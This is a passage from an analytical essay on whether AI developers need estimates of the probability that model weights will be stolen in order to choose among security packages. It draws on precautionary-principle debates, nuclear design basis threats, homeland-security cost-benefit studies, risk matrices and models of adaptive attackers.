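Critics of precaution object that caution can also cause disasters. In "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson considered the rule that people should ban any activity that might lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely, and pointed out that the ban might lead to one too. For instance, cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war. The rule would then require people to reject both the emissions and the cuts.

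Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation, inaction and everything in between carry some risk, so a strong precautionary principle would rule out every option. He thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers, often vivid or recent ones, and overlook others.

The objection is serious for AI developers. Suppose Package B slows a careful developer so much that a reckless competitor takes the lead. The competitor's model might be easier to steal, or the competitor might release it without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has made a similar argument against pausing development unilaterally. The careful developer would face a possible catastrophe whether or not it bought Package B, so a rule to avoid possible catastrophes could not help it choose.

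Supporters of precaution reply that the two dangers may not be equally credible. Gardiner's fourth condition would exclude a catastrophe like Manson's nuclear war, which depends on a long chain of unlikely events. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided people also consider what prevention costs and what new dangers it creates.

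This reply works when one of the dangers is far-fetched, but losing the lead to a careless competitor is a realistic danger, so the developer has to ask which danger is greater. If p is 2%, Package B lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe through theft from 0.02% to 0.002%, a reduction of 0.018 percentage points. If p is 30%, the reduction is 0.27 points. Suppose the delay raised the chance of an equally severe catastrophe at a competitor by 0.1 points a year. Buying B would then raise the overall chance of catastrophe if p is 2% and lower it if p is 30%, so a developer whose only aim was to avoid catastrophe would still need to know p.

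### Pascal's mugging

If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can seem to justify any expense. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a short dialogue between a mugger and the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one. Pascal can find nothing wrong with the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

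A consultant could do the same to a developer. Whatever security the developer had already bought, the consultant could describe a still larger catastrophe and demand another $10 billion to prevent it. Abandoning probabilities would make the developer easier to exploit, because it could no longer reject the story as almost certainly false.

Weight theft is very different from the mugger's offer because the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. If p is between 2% and 30% and a theft has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the yearly chance of catastrophe is between one in 5,000 and about one in 330. People insure their homes against risks of roughly this size. The comparison with the mugger is fairer for more extreme versions of the argument, in which someone concedes that extinction is extremely unlikely but insists that the infinite loss is reason enough to guard against it.

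Gardiner and Hopster would exclude the mugger's story because it isn't a realistic possibility. That is sensible, but it requires some judgement about likelihood. A person can call a threat realistic without deciding whether its probability is 1% or 10%, but not while believing that it is one in 10 quadrillion. The view that probabilities should play no part therefore has to be weakened to allow a rough estimate for discarding far-fetched threats, with probabilities ignored after that. This weaker view is close to the break-even argument, which also requires only a judgement about whether the probability is above some low threshold.

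### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators in the United States require strong protection without saying how likely an attack is. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that operators must plan to defeat. These attackers are well trained and willing to kill or be killed. They may enter at several points at once with automatic weapons and explosives, and an insider may disable alarms or join the attack. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water and for cyberattacks.

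According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, the agency's rules have included descriptions of attackers since 1979, and operators must defend against those attackers "with high assurance". Security teams can therefore build and test defenses against a definite threat. Inspectors can stage a mock attack to see whether the guards stop it, and an operator that fails can't excuse itself by arguing that real attacks are rare. The industry does use probabilities for accidents, through probabilistic safety analysis, but an attacker, unlike a failing pump, chooses when to strike.

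RAND's security levels for model weights also describe attackers by their numbers, skills and budgets. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems of security regulation, including the nuclear one, and sketched several options for AI. The strictest is a set of mandatory government standards whose goals include protection against state attackers. They think these standards may be warranted if policymakers believe advanced AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm to society.

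Someone still has to decide which attackers to include. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that when the nuclear commission revised its description in 2003, it said a plant's private guards could not reasonably be expected to defend against some threats, such as an attack from the air. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that revision. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that the commission's staff changed some of their recommendations, including some on weapons, after the industry objected. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but GAO found that the process still made it appear that the commission had considered what the industry could feasibly defend against rather than the terrorist threat itself.

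Cost and likelihood can influence the decision about which attacker to guard against, even when the published rule mentions neither. A stated probability would at least give outsiders a figure to challenge.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is reconsidering how much protection to require. Its proposed rule from June, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance". In 2016 the commission decided that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The proposed rule would also let operators of some spent fuel stores stop planning for the design basis threat, because an attack there would do less damage than one on a working reactor. The commission expects the whole proposal, which also covers areas such as drug testing, to save about $45 million to $52 million a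 year.

In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the changes could let plant owners dismiss their armed guards and rely on local police, who might arrive too late. It welcomes stronger protection for certain nuclear fuels that terrorists could use in weapons. The dispute is partly about how much to spend on safety, and an AI developer faces the same question when it chooses between SL4 and SL5.

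### Robust decision making

RAND researchers developed another method for planning under deep uncertainty, called robust decision making. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners using this method start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail, whereas planners usually forecast the future and then choose the best plan for it.

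Planners first agree on their goals and list the quantities they are unsure about. They then use a computer model to test a plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of values for those quantities, without deciding how likely each combination is. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common. They can then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

Lempert and David Groves used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then consider how to prepare for those conditions instead of arguing over a single climate forecast.

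Suppose the developer in the running example wants to keep the expected loss after protection below $10 billion a year. It is unsure of p, the harm H and whether Package B works as well as promised. The table shows when each package would miss the goal.

| Package | Share of p it removes | Fails if p is above (H = $200 billion) | Fails if p is above (H = $1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 2% |
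| B, as promised | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| B, if no better than A | 50% | 10% | 2% |

If H is $200 billion and B works as promised, B meets the goal across the developer's whole range. If H is $1 trillion, even a fully effective B misses the goal once p exceeds 10%. If B is no better than A, the developer pays $9 billion more each year and still misses the goal under the same conditions as with A.

The developer needs to know whether p is above or below 10%, whether B stops more attackers than A, and whether H could be as high as $1 trillion. These questions are more useful than asking for the exact value of p, and rough answers may be enough. The developer could also buy A now, prepare to install B, and decide in advance what would make it switch, such as signs that a state has begun to target its staff. That would save money if the warning came early, but B might take longer to install than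 a determined attacker needs to steal the weights.

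## The case that the cost of protection makes the probability matter

People who think the breach probability, p, matters accept that some protection is worth buying at any plausible p. But they argue that a developer also has to decide how much to buy. Moving from Package A to Package B, for example, would cost another $9 billion a year. Each further step should reduce expected loss by at least its extra cost, and the size of that reduction depends on p.

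### Comparing Package B with Package A

If H is $200 billion, the expected loss with present defences is 200p billion dollars a year. A removes half of that and B removes 90%. After subtracting what each package costs, the yearly net benefits in billions of dollars are

A: 100p − 1

B: 180p − 10

Package B is better when 180p − 10 > 100p − 1. That simplifies to 80p > 9, or p > 11.25%, which falls within the developer's range of 2% to 30%. The developer therefore can't tell which package is better without judging whether p is above 11.25%.

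Comparing B only with the present defences can easily lead to the wrong choice. If p is 8%, B would pay for itself, with a net benefit of $4.4 billion a year. But A would bring a net benefit of $7 billion, because moving from A to B would cost $9 billion and remove only $6.4 billion of expected loss.

How much p matters depends on H. If H is below about $6.7 billion, neither package is worth buying even at p = 30%. If H is above $1.125 trillion, B is the best choice throughout the developer's range for p. Between those figures, the best choice changes somewhere within that range.

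### What learning p is worth

Suppose the developer thinks p is 2%, 10% or 30%, and gives these values weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows the yearly net benefit of each package.

| p | Weight | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | $1 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| 10% | 0.4 | $9 billion | $8 billion |
| 30% | 0.2 | $29 billion | $44 billion |
| Weighted average | | $9.8 billion | $9.44 billion |

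A developer that has to choose now should buy A, by a narrow margin. If it could learn p first, it would buy A at 2% or 10% and B at 30%. Its average result would then be

0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 44 = $12.8 billion

The value of information, meaning the improvement in the average result, is $12.8 billion minus $9.8 billion, or $3 billion a year.

Learning p was worth nothing when the developer could choose only between A and its present defences, because A was better at all three values. With B available, the developer would switch to B only if p were 30%. Switching would then gain $15 billion a year, and a one-in-five chance of that gain is worth $3 billion. If the developer gave 30% a weight of only 0.05 and split the remaining weight equally between the other two values, learning p would be worth $0.75 billion.

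Research on p could be worth at most $3 billion a year. A study that showed only whether p was above or below 11.25% would be worth the full amount, because a more precise estimate wouldn't change the developer's choice. For example, the developer would buy A whether p was 2% or 10%.

The developer can again buy A while it studies p, but if the study takes six months and p turns out to be 30%, the developer will have lost $7.5 billion by not buying B at the start. A developer that especially fears large losses could reasonably skip the study and buy B now, because the two averages differ by only $0.36 billion and B leaves a much smaller expected loss if p is high.

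### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

Many organisations never state a probability, but their spending can imply one. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, showed how to calculate it in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). His "inverse" cost-benefit analysis uses what people spend on protection to calculate the probability that would justify that spending, whereas the ordinary kind uses a probability to calculate how much protection is worth buying.

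*The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, describes Posner's method for judging whether people spend enough on reducing a danger. Posner divides the yearly spending by the loss the danger would cause. If the best estimate of the danger's probability is much higher than the result, people should spend more. For example, Posner put spending on the asteroid threat at about $4 million a year and the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, which gives a yearly probability of about one in 750 million. Parson cites an estimate of about one in 250,000 for such a strike, which is 3,000 times as high.

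The implied probability depends heavily on which spending counts. Posner compared $2 billion a year of US spending on biological defence research with a $1 quadrillion loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans, which implies a probability of one in 500,000. In Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, the journalist Ronald Bailey objects that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect against such attacks. He guesses that including them raises the implied probability to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. An AI developer would face the same difficulty, because its ordinary computer security also helps to protect the model weights.

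Parson's own objection is that Posner uses total spending, when the decision depends on what the next dollar would achieve. If nothing can make a danger less likely, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however large the loss. Parson also considers a case in which each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by about a%. The best level of spending, E, then satisfies

E / L = a × P

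where L is the loss and P is the probability that remains. Posner's simple division assumes that a is 1. If a were 0.5, spending would be at its best level when the division gave only half of the true probability.

Comparing A and B avoids this problem because it uses the extra cost and extra benefit of each step. If a developer counts all the harm to society, puts H at $200 billion, and buys A but not B, its choices imply that p is between 1% and 11.25%. Posner's division would give $1 billion / $200 billion, or 0.5%, which is too low to justify buying even A.

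Outsiders can then ask whether the implied figure is believable. If the developer's own security team puts p at 20%, leaders who decline B must distrust the estimate, doubt that B works, or be leaving some of the harm out of their calculation. The mismatch is greater for a company that publicly warns of a $20 trillion loss and still declines B, because it would be acting as if p were below about 0.11%.

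A company might well ignore losses that fall on others. Suppose it would bear only $20 billion of the harm from a theft. Even if a theft were certain, B's advantage over A would be worth only 0.4 × $20 billion, or $8 billion, to the company. It would decline B at every value of p, so outsiders could not infer from its refusal how likely it thought a theft was.

### US spending on homeland security

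The United States greatly increased its spending on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and Mark Stewart, an engineer who studies risk, asked how many attacks the new measures would have to stop to be worth their cost. They searched Department of Homeland Security documents for estimates of how likely an attack was, and found only vague words such as "high" and "imminent".

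The break-even calculation is the same as for Package A, but the cost is the $75 billion increase in annual spending. It assumes that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percentage points. It also leaves out many costs, including passengers' lost time at airports and the extra road deaths among people who drive to avoid delays. All these choices favour the spending. Dividing $75 billion by 45% of the loss from an attack gives the number of attacks that would have to occur each year without the new measures for the spending to break even.

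| Loss from one attack | Example | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, if it had worked | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York | 1 every 30 years |

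Mueller and Stewart concluded that the extra spending was excessive. For small attacks, a rough probability is enough to reject the spending, because terrorists clearly would not otherwise have carried out more than four Times Square bombings a day. A rough probability is also enough to justify Package A.

The loss from the 2001 attacks happens to equal H in the running example. Package A pays for itself if the yearly probability of that loss is above 1%. For the homeland security measures to pay for themselves, the probability would have to be above about 83%, mainly because they cost 75 times as much. A large possible loss therefore doesn't show that protection is worth buying until someone compares it with the price.

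*Evaluating counterterrorism spending*, a later paper by the same two authors, concludes a little more cautiously that the increase was probably too large. The paper assesses all the new spending together, so it can't separate good measures from wasteful ones, and it acknowledges that some measures may be worth their cost.

### Probability neglect

Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of "probability neglect", a term Sunstein (2002) used in *Probability Neglect* for people's tendency, when their emotions are strong, to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. He gives the example of someone who pays $100 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. That may just be caution, but if they would also pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, the probability is hardly affecting their decision.

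Government procedures can have the same fault. According to Mueller and Stewart, the Department of Homeland Security often gave possible targets up to 80 points for their vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could score 80 plus 0 and rank above a target that was certain to be attacked and scored 50 plus 20. Multiplying the scores would give the first target zero.

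People may also neglect a probability because it sounds small. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) discusses the flood that struck New Orleans in 2005. Government engineers had put its probability at 0.33% a year, which amounts to almost 10% over thirty years.

A developer is open to the charge of probability neglect if it hears about a $20 trillion catastrophe and buys B without asking how likely the catastrophe is, but not if it checks that p is above 1% and then buys A. Sunstein also exempts cases in which nobody can assign a probability, so supporters of precaution can accept his account and argue that weight theft is one of those cases.

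### Attacks larger than those of 2001

Critics say that Mueller underestimates terrorism. In *I'd Rather Err on the Side of the Believers* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security responded to an earlier essay by Mueller, saying that officials, if anything, did not take the threat seriously enough. Eller and Gerber (2010), in *Contemplating the Role of Precision and Range in Homeland Security Policy Analysis*, argued that another of Mueller's earlier analyses was not an adequate basis for decisions about rare attacks with severe consequences.

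The disagreement is partly about how well past attacks predict future ones. In a 2005 online discussion, someone suggested to Posner that cars were more dangerous than terrorists. He asked how anyone could know that, given the possibility of a nuclear attack. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) complained that he had abandoned the cost-benefit methods that made him famous.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) point out that most research treats attacks on the scale of 2001 as outliers and concentrates on typical ones. Using a worldwide database, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance that at least one attack as deadly as those of 2001 would have happened since 1968, so such an attack was not a freak event. But spread evenly over about four decades, those figures amount to only 0.3% to 1% a year, and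 the spending would be justified only if there were about one such attack a year.

The critics' argument is stronger for nuclear terrorism. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) uses an illustrative probability of 4% a year, based on several authors' subjective estimates. At that probability, the benefit for the $5 trillion attack on New York would be 0.04 × $5 trillion × 0.45, or $90 billion a year, which is more than the $75 billion cost. At 1%, the benefit would be only $22.5 billion. We can't tell from past attacks which probability is closer to the truth, since no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb.

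Mueller and Stewart reasonably reply that someone who fears nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it, and that most homeland security spending protects against much smaller attacks. The assumption that this spending removes 45% of the risk is therefore especially doubtful for a nuclear bomb. A developer could make a similar mistake by justifying Package B with the harm a hostile state might do, but spending most of the $10 billion on measures that stop only criminals.

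### Other uses of the money

A developer cannot use money spent on B for anything else. Mueller and Stewart cite a group of experts who estimated that $2 billion spent on vaccination and nutrition programmes in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives. An AI company is unlikely to spend its security budget on vaccines, but it might spend the money on testing its models for dangerous abilities, blocking misuse by its customers, or helping hospitals and power companies defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks.

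These alternatives can raise the probability at which B is worth buying. Suppose the developer has A and $9 billion left to spend. It could upgrade to B, or it could pay for better defences against engineered diseases, which would reduce expected losses by $12 billion a year. The upgrade would reduce them by 80p billion dollars, so it is the better use of the money only if p is above 15%. If p were 12%, the upgrade would be worth slightly more than it costs, but the defences would be worth more.

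Protection also takes staff time. Researchers who study how a model works internally usually need access to its weights, so strict limits on access can slow safety research as well as commercial work. If that research would have made the model less dangerous, the delay offsets some of the benefit of protecting it.

Probabilities are also needed to choose between dangers that look equally bad. In *Risk Analysis and Worst-Case Thinking*, Osama Salah, an IT security specialist, criticises security teams that plan only for the worst case. He asks what such a team would do about two threats with the same worst outcome. If one is likely to happen much more often, it should usually get more of the money, but a team that has refused to consider probabilities cannot tell which one that is.

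Martin and Pindyck show that a society should not always prevent every catastrophe that seems worth preventing, even if it can estimate the costs and benefits. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless prevented, and each would halve what people can consume. Preventing either one is worth giving up 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each project is worthwhile by itself. But people who have already made one large sacrifice find the next one more painful, and preventing the second catastrophe is worth only 33% of what they have left. The best plan is therefore to prevent only one.

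Their example also gives a reason for protection. If there were only one catastrophe, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption. A second catastrophe raises that to 40%, because people who expect to be poorer value what they can save more highly.

Martin and Pindyck applied their method to rough figures for seven dangers and found that the results depended on how strongly people dislike risk. If people dislike it moderately, society should prevent five of the dangers and accept climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If they dislike it more strongly, society should prevent climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

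These effects matter only when the projects are large compared with the whole economy, or when there are many of them. Package B costs about 0.01% of what the world produces in a year, so the effect would be negligible for society as a whole. A company has a much smaller budget and may be unable to afford every measure that is worth its cost.

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues that governments should not avoid these comparisons by giving one catastrophe almost unlimited weight, as some people would, because that would impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. It also argues that many measures against catastrophe pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so taking account of cost doesn't have to mean doing little.

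A developer also can't divide a budget by giving a catastrophe unlimited weight. If it did this only for theft of its model's weights, it would spend every spare dollar on preventing theft, even after further spending had almost stopped helping. But an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could be just as bad, so they would deserve unlimited weight too, and the developer would have to compare how much each project reduces the chance of catastrophe. If 1% of thefts lead to catastrophe, upgrading from A to B lowers the yearly chance by 0.008 percentage points when p is 2% and by 0.12 points when p is 30%. If the same $9 billion could lower the chance of an equally severe pandemic by 0.05 points, the upgrade would be the better choice only if p were above 12.5%.

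## The case that estimates are needed to choose among security controls

A developer that has decided on maximal protection still can't install all of it at once. It has to hire staff, replace equipment and change how its researchers work, and a thief may strike before it has finished. It therefore has to choose which security control to install first, based on how a thief is most likely to get in and how much of the danger each control would remove. Established risk management methods help organisations rank such improvements, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers of the most advanced AI have made limited use of them.

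### Three routes and three controls

Suppose the yearly breach probability is 10%, made up of 6% from insiders, 3% from remote intrusion and 1% from suppliers. One control is available for each route, all three cost the same, and the developer can afford only one this year.

| Route | Yearly probability | Share the control removes | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 6% | 50% | 3.0 |
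| Remote intrusion | 3% | 80% | 2.4 |
| Suppliers | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |

The developer should start with the insider control. It removes a smaller share of the risk it targets than the other controls do, but insider theft accounts for most of the total risk. If the average harm from a theft is $200 billion, the insider control reduces the expected loss by $6 billion a year and the remote intrusion control by $4.8 billion.

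The order matters even if the developer will eventually buy all three controls. If it adds one at the start of each year, starting with the one for insiders and ending with the one for suppliers, the breach probability is 7.0% in the first year, 4.6% in the second and 3.7% in the third. In the opposite order, the probabilities are 9.1%, 6.7% and 3.7%, which adds $8.4 billion to the expected loss over the three years.

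Suppose the advisers have underestimated every route by a factor of three. The true probabilities are then 18%, 9% and 3%, and the controls remove 9.0, 7.2 and 2.7 points, so the insider control is still the best. But if the advisers have instead confused the first two routes, so that insiders account for 3% and remote intrusion for 6%, the insider control removes only 1.5 points and the remote intrusion control removes 4.8. Starting with insiders would then forgo $6.6 billion a year. The developer can therefore make this choice without knowing the overall level of risk, as long as it knows how the routes compare.

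The comparison can be rough. The insider control is better whenever insiders are more than 1.6 times as likely as remote intruders to cause a theft, because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The advisers estimate that insiders are twice as likely, which is fairly close to that threshold, but a wrong choice near the threshold makes little difference. If the true figures were 5.5% and 3.5%, the insider control would reduce the risk of theft by only 0.05 percentage points less than the remote intrusion control. Large errors matter more, including errors about the controls themselves. If the insider control removed 30% of the insider risk instead of 50%, it would reduce the risk of theft by only 1.8 percentage points.

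The overall level of risk does matter when the developer decides how many controls to buy, as it did in the choice between Package A and Package B.

### Grids of high, medium and low

Many organisations rank risks without using percentages. They place each risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and colour the squares green, yellow or red. In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

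Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe one of Cox's examples, a grid with two rows and two columns. A danger is low risk if its frequency and severity are both low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk if only one is high. In the example, frequency and severity always add up to the same number, so more severe dangers are rarer.

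Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, "high" begins at 0.5, and every danger's two scores add up to 0.75. A danger with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A danger with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.035. A manager who trusted the grid would deal with the smaller danger first. In this example, every medium danger is smaller than every low one, so ranking them at random would give better results than using the grid.

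Cox also looked for ways to colour the squares that would avoid the worst mistakes. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, explains his three rules. Every red danger must be larger than every green one. A green danger that gradually becomes more likely and more severe must turn yellow before it turns red. Dangers of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the extremes.

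Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid satisfies all three rules. The bottom row and the left-hand column are green, the top right-hand square is red, and the rest are yellow. Any danger in the lowest band of likelihood is therefore green, however severe it is. If each band covers a third of the scale, a catastrophe with a 30% chance of happening falls in the same green square as one with a 0.1% chance, so the grid cannot help someone who has to tell the two apart.

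Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The most severe of these infections tend to be the rarest. Their grid correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, although the largest "low" risk was 1,000 times the smallest. The kind of error Cox described appeared only when they added hypothetical infections that followed the pattern in the data. They concluded that a grid can inform a decision but should not determine it.

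A grid would be even less useful for the three-route example. A theft does the same harm by any route, so all three routes belong in the same column. If the bands for likelihood were 20 percentage points wide, like those in RAND's scores, the routes would also be in the same row. The grid also wouldn't show how much of each danger a control removes.

Exact figures can also mislead a developer that considers the size of each danger but not the cost of reducing it. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared several ranking rules in simulations. Simple rules such as probability times impact sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the best possible reduction in risk. Ranking by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets.

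Suppose the insider control costs $2 billion and removes 3.0 points, while the remote intrusion control costs $1 billion and removes 2.4. The remote intrusion control ranks first under the rule because it removes 2.4 points per billion dollars, compared with 1.5 for the insider control. But if the developer has exactly $2 billion and these are the only controls available, following the rule leaves $1 billion unspent and removes fewer points than buying the insider control. A developer that can afford only one or two controls should compare the possible combinations directly.

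### Attackers who change their route

The three-route example leaves out how thieves respond to defences. A thief who finds that a developer watches its staff closely may approach a supplier instead. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox criticised a formula that US agencies used to assess terrorism risk. It multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and the harm it would do. Cox argued that analysts can make serious mistakes if they assign probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how those opponents adapt.

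Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an extreme example. Experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail, so he chooses the middle one. Any ranking will be wrong, because the attacker uses it to choose his attack.

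Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can do his own research. In another example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from B to 100,000 and leave A alone, or reduce the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Based on the original probabilities, the attacker will choose B, so the defender seems to have good reason to focus on B.

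But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case he would try A. Concentrating on B saves an average of 540,000 lives, while dividing the defences saves 576,000. The table shows the average number of deaths under three assumptions about what the attacker can learn.

| What the attacker can find out first | Defend against B only | Divide the defences |
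|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can limit the worst-case average to 144,000 deaths by dividing the defences. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedging, which follows the same rule as Γ-maximin.

Records of past attacks can be misleading too. In another invented example, 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did. A defender who saw only those figures would strengthen the defences against A. But skilled attackers had mostly used A, while unskilled ones had mostly used B. Both groups did better with B: skilled attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, and unskilled attackers 10% with B and 5% with A. Stronger defences against A could therefore push attackers towards the method that works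 better for them. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a route that looks safe only because just amateurs have tried it.

### The three routes with an adaptable attacker

We can't tell from the original figures of 6%, 3% and 1% why insiders are the most likely route. Suppose there is one attempt a year and every route has a 10% chance of success. If attackers use insiders 60% of the time, remote intrusion 30% and suppliers 10%, we get the same three figures. The table compares attackers who keep choosing routes in these proportions with an attacker who learns which controls are in place and takes the easiest remaining route.

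| Controls in place | Breach probability if attackers keep their habits | Breach probability if the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Insiders | 7.0% | 10% |
| Insiders and remote intrusion | 4.6% | 10% |
| All three | 3.7% | 5% |

The first two controls the developer buys, in whatever order, achieve nothing against the adaptable attacker, because a route with a 10% chance of success remains open. The third lowers the probability to 5%, the remaining chance of success through insiders.

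The order in which a developer buys controls does matter if some routes are easier than others. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success through insiders, 6% through remote intrusion and 2% through suppliers. The attacker starts with insiders because that route is easiest. If the developer halves that chance to 5%, the attacker switches to remote intrusion and the breach probability falls to 6%. Buying either of the other controls first would not lower the breach probability, since the attacker would still use insiders. The developer therefore needs to know which route is easiest and how much harder the next one is. How often attackers used each route in the past matters much less.

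Real attackers probably fall between these extremes. A criminal group that breaks into computers may not know how to recruit an employee, but a large intelligence agency can try both. If half of the attackers kept their habits and half adapted, and every route started with a 10% chance of success, the first control would remove 1.5 points if it covered insiders, 1.2 if it covered remote intrusion and 0.45 if it covered suppliers. Each figure is half the original, so the order is the same.

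### Estimates that allow for adaptation

Some defenders of the formula think Brown and Cox criticize it too strongly. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that threat, vulnerability and consequence are a suitable framework for breaking risk into parts. Barry Ezell, a risk analyst who had defended the method, replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't allow for what only the terrorists know.

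It is sensible to ask separately whether someone will attack, whether they will succeed and how much harm they would do, but it is a mistake to assume that the answers stay the same when the defences change.

Cox proposes a two-level model, similar to a game in which the defender moves first. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible set of defences, then chooses the set that leaves the attacker with the worst options. The right-hand column of the previous table is a simple version of this calculation. The calculation requires an estimate of how likely an attempt by each route is to succeed, but not of how often attackers will choose that route.

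Developers can also map the steps that each route requires and look for steps the routes share, a method often called attack-path analysis. A thief who reaches the weights by any route still has to get a copy of a very large file out of the developer's systems. A control that halved the chance of success at that last step would lower the breach probability from 10% to 5%, whether or not attackers adapted and however the 10% was divided among the routes. If such a control costs no more than the other three, the developer should buy it first. Even against attackers who never adapt, it would reduce the breach probability more than the insider control would, as long as it removed more than 30% of the total. Developers can therefore choose a control without an accurate estimate for each route, though they can miss a route that nobody thought of.

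Another way to compare routes is to hire people to attack the system, as the Coast Guard's rule for ships and ports requires. A good team looks for the easiest way in, as a thief would, so its results show where the defences are weakest. The results are less useful for estimating the overall probability of a breach. If ten independent attempts all fail, each could still have had a 26% chance of success, because at that rate all ten would fail about one time in 20. A hired team also has less time and money than a state, and it has to obey the law.

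### The reactor study of 1975

Nuclear engineers have had a long public argument about whether estimates can usefully rank dangers when their absolute values are unreliable. Early American regulators required reactor designers to prepare for a list of "credible" accidents, much as the later design basis threat listed attackers. The regulators relied on engineers' judgement, rather than calculated probabilities, to decide which accidents were credible.

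Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes several failed attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor accident. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's Hanford reactors, proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the small faults and mistakes that could lead to one. The company's staff admitted in 1964 that they had not managed to do this. A 1957 government report estimated the consequences of a major accident, but there was no method for calculating how likely one was.

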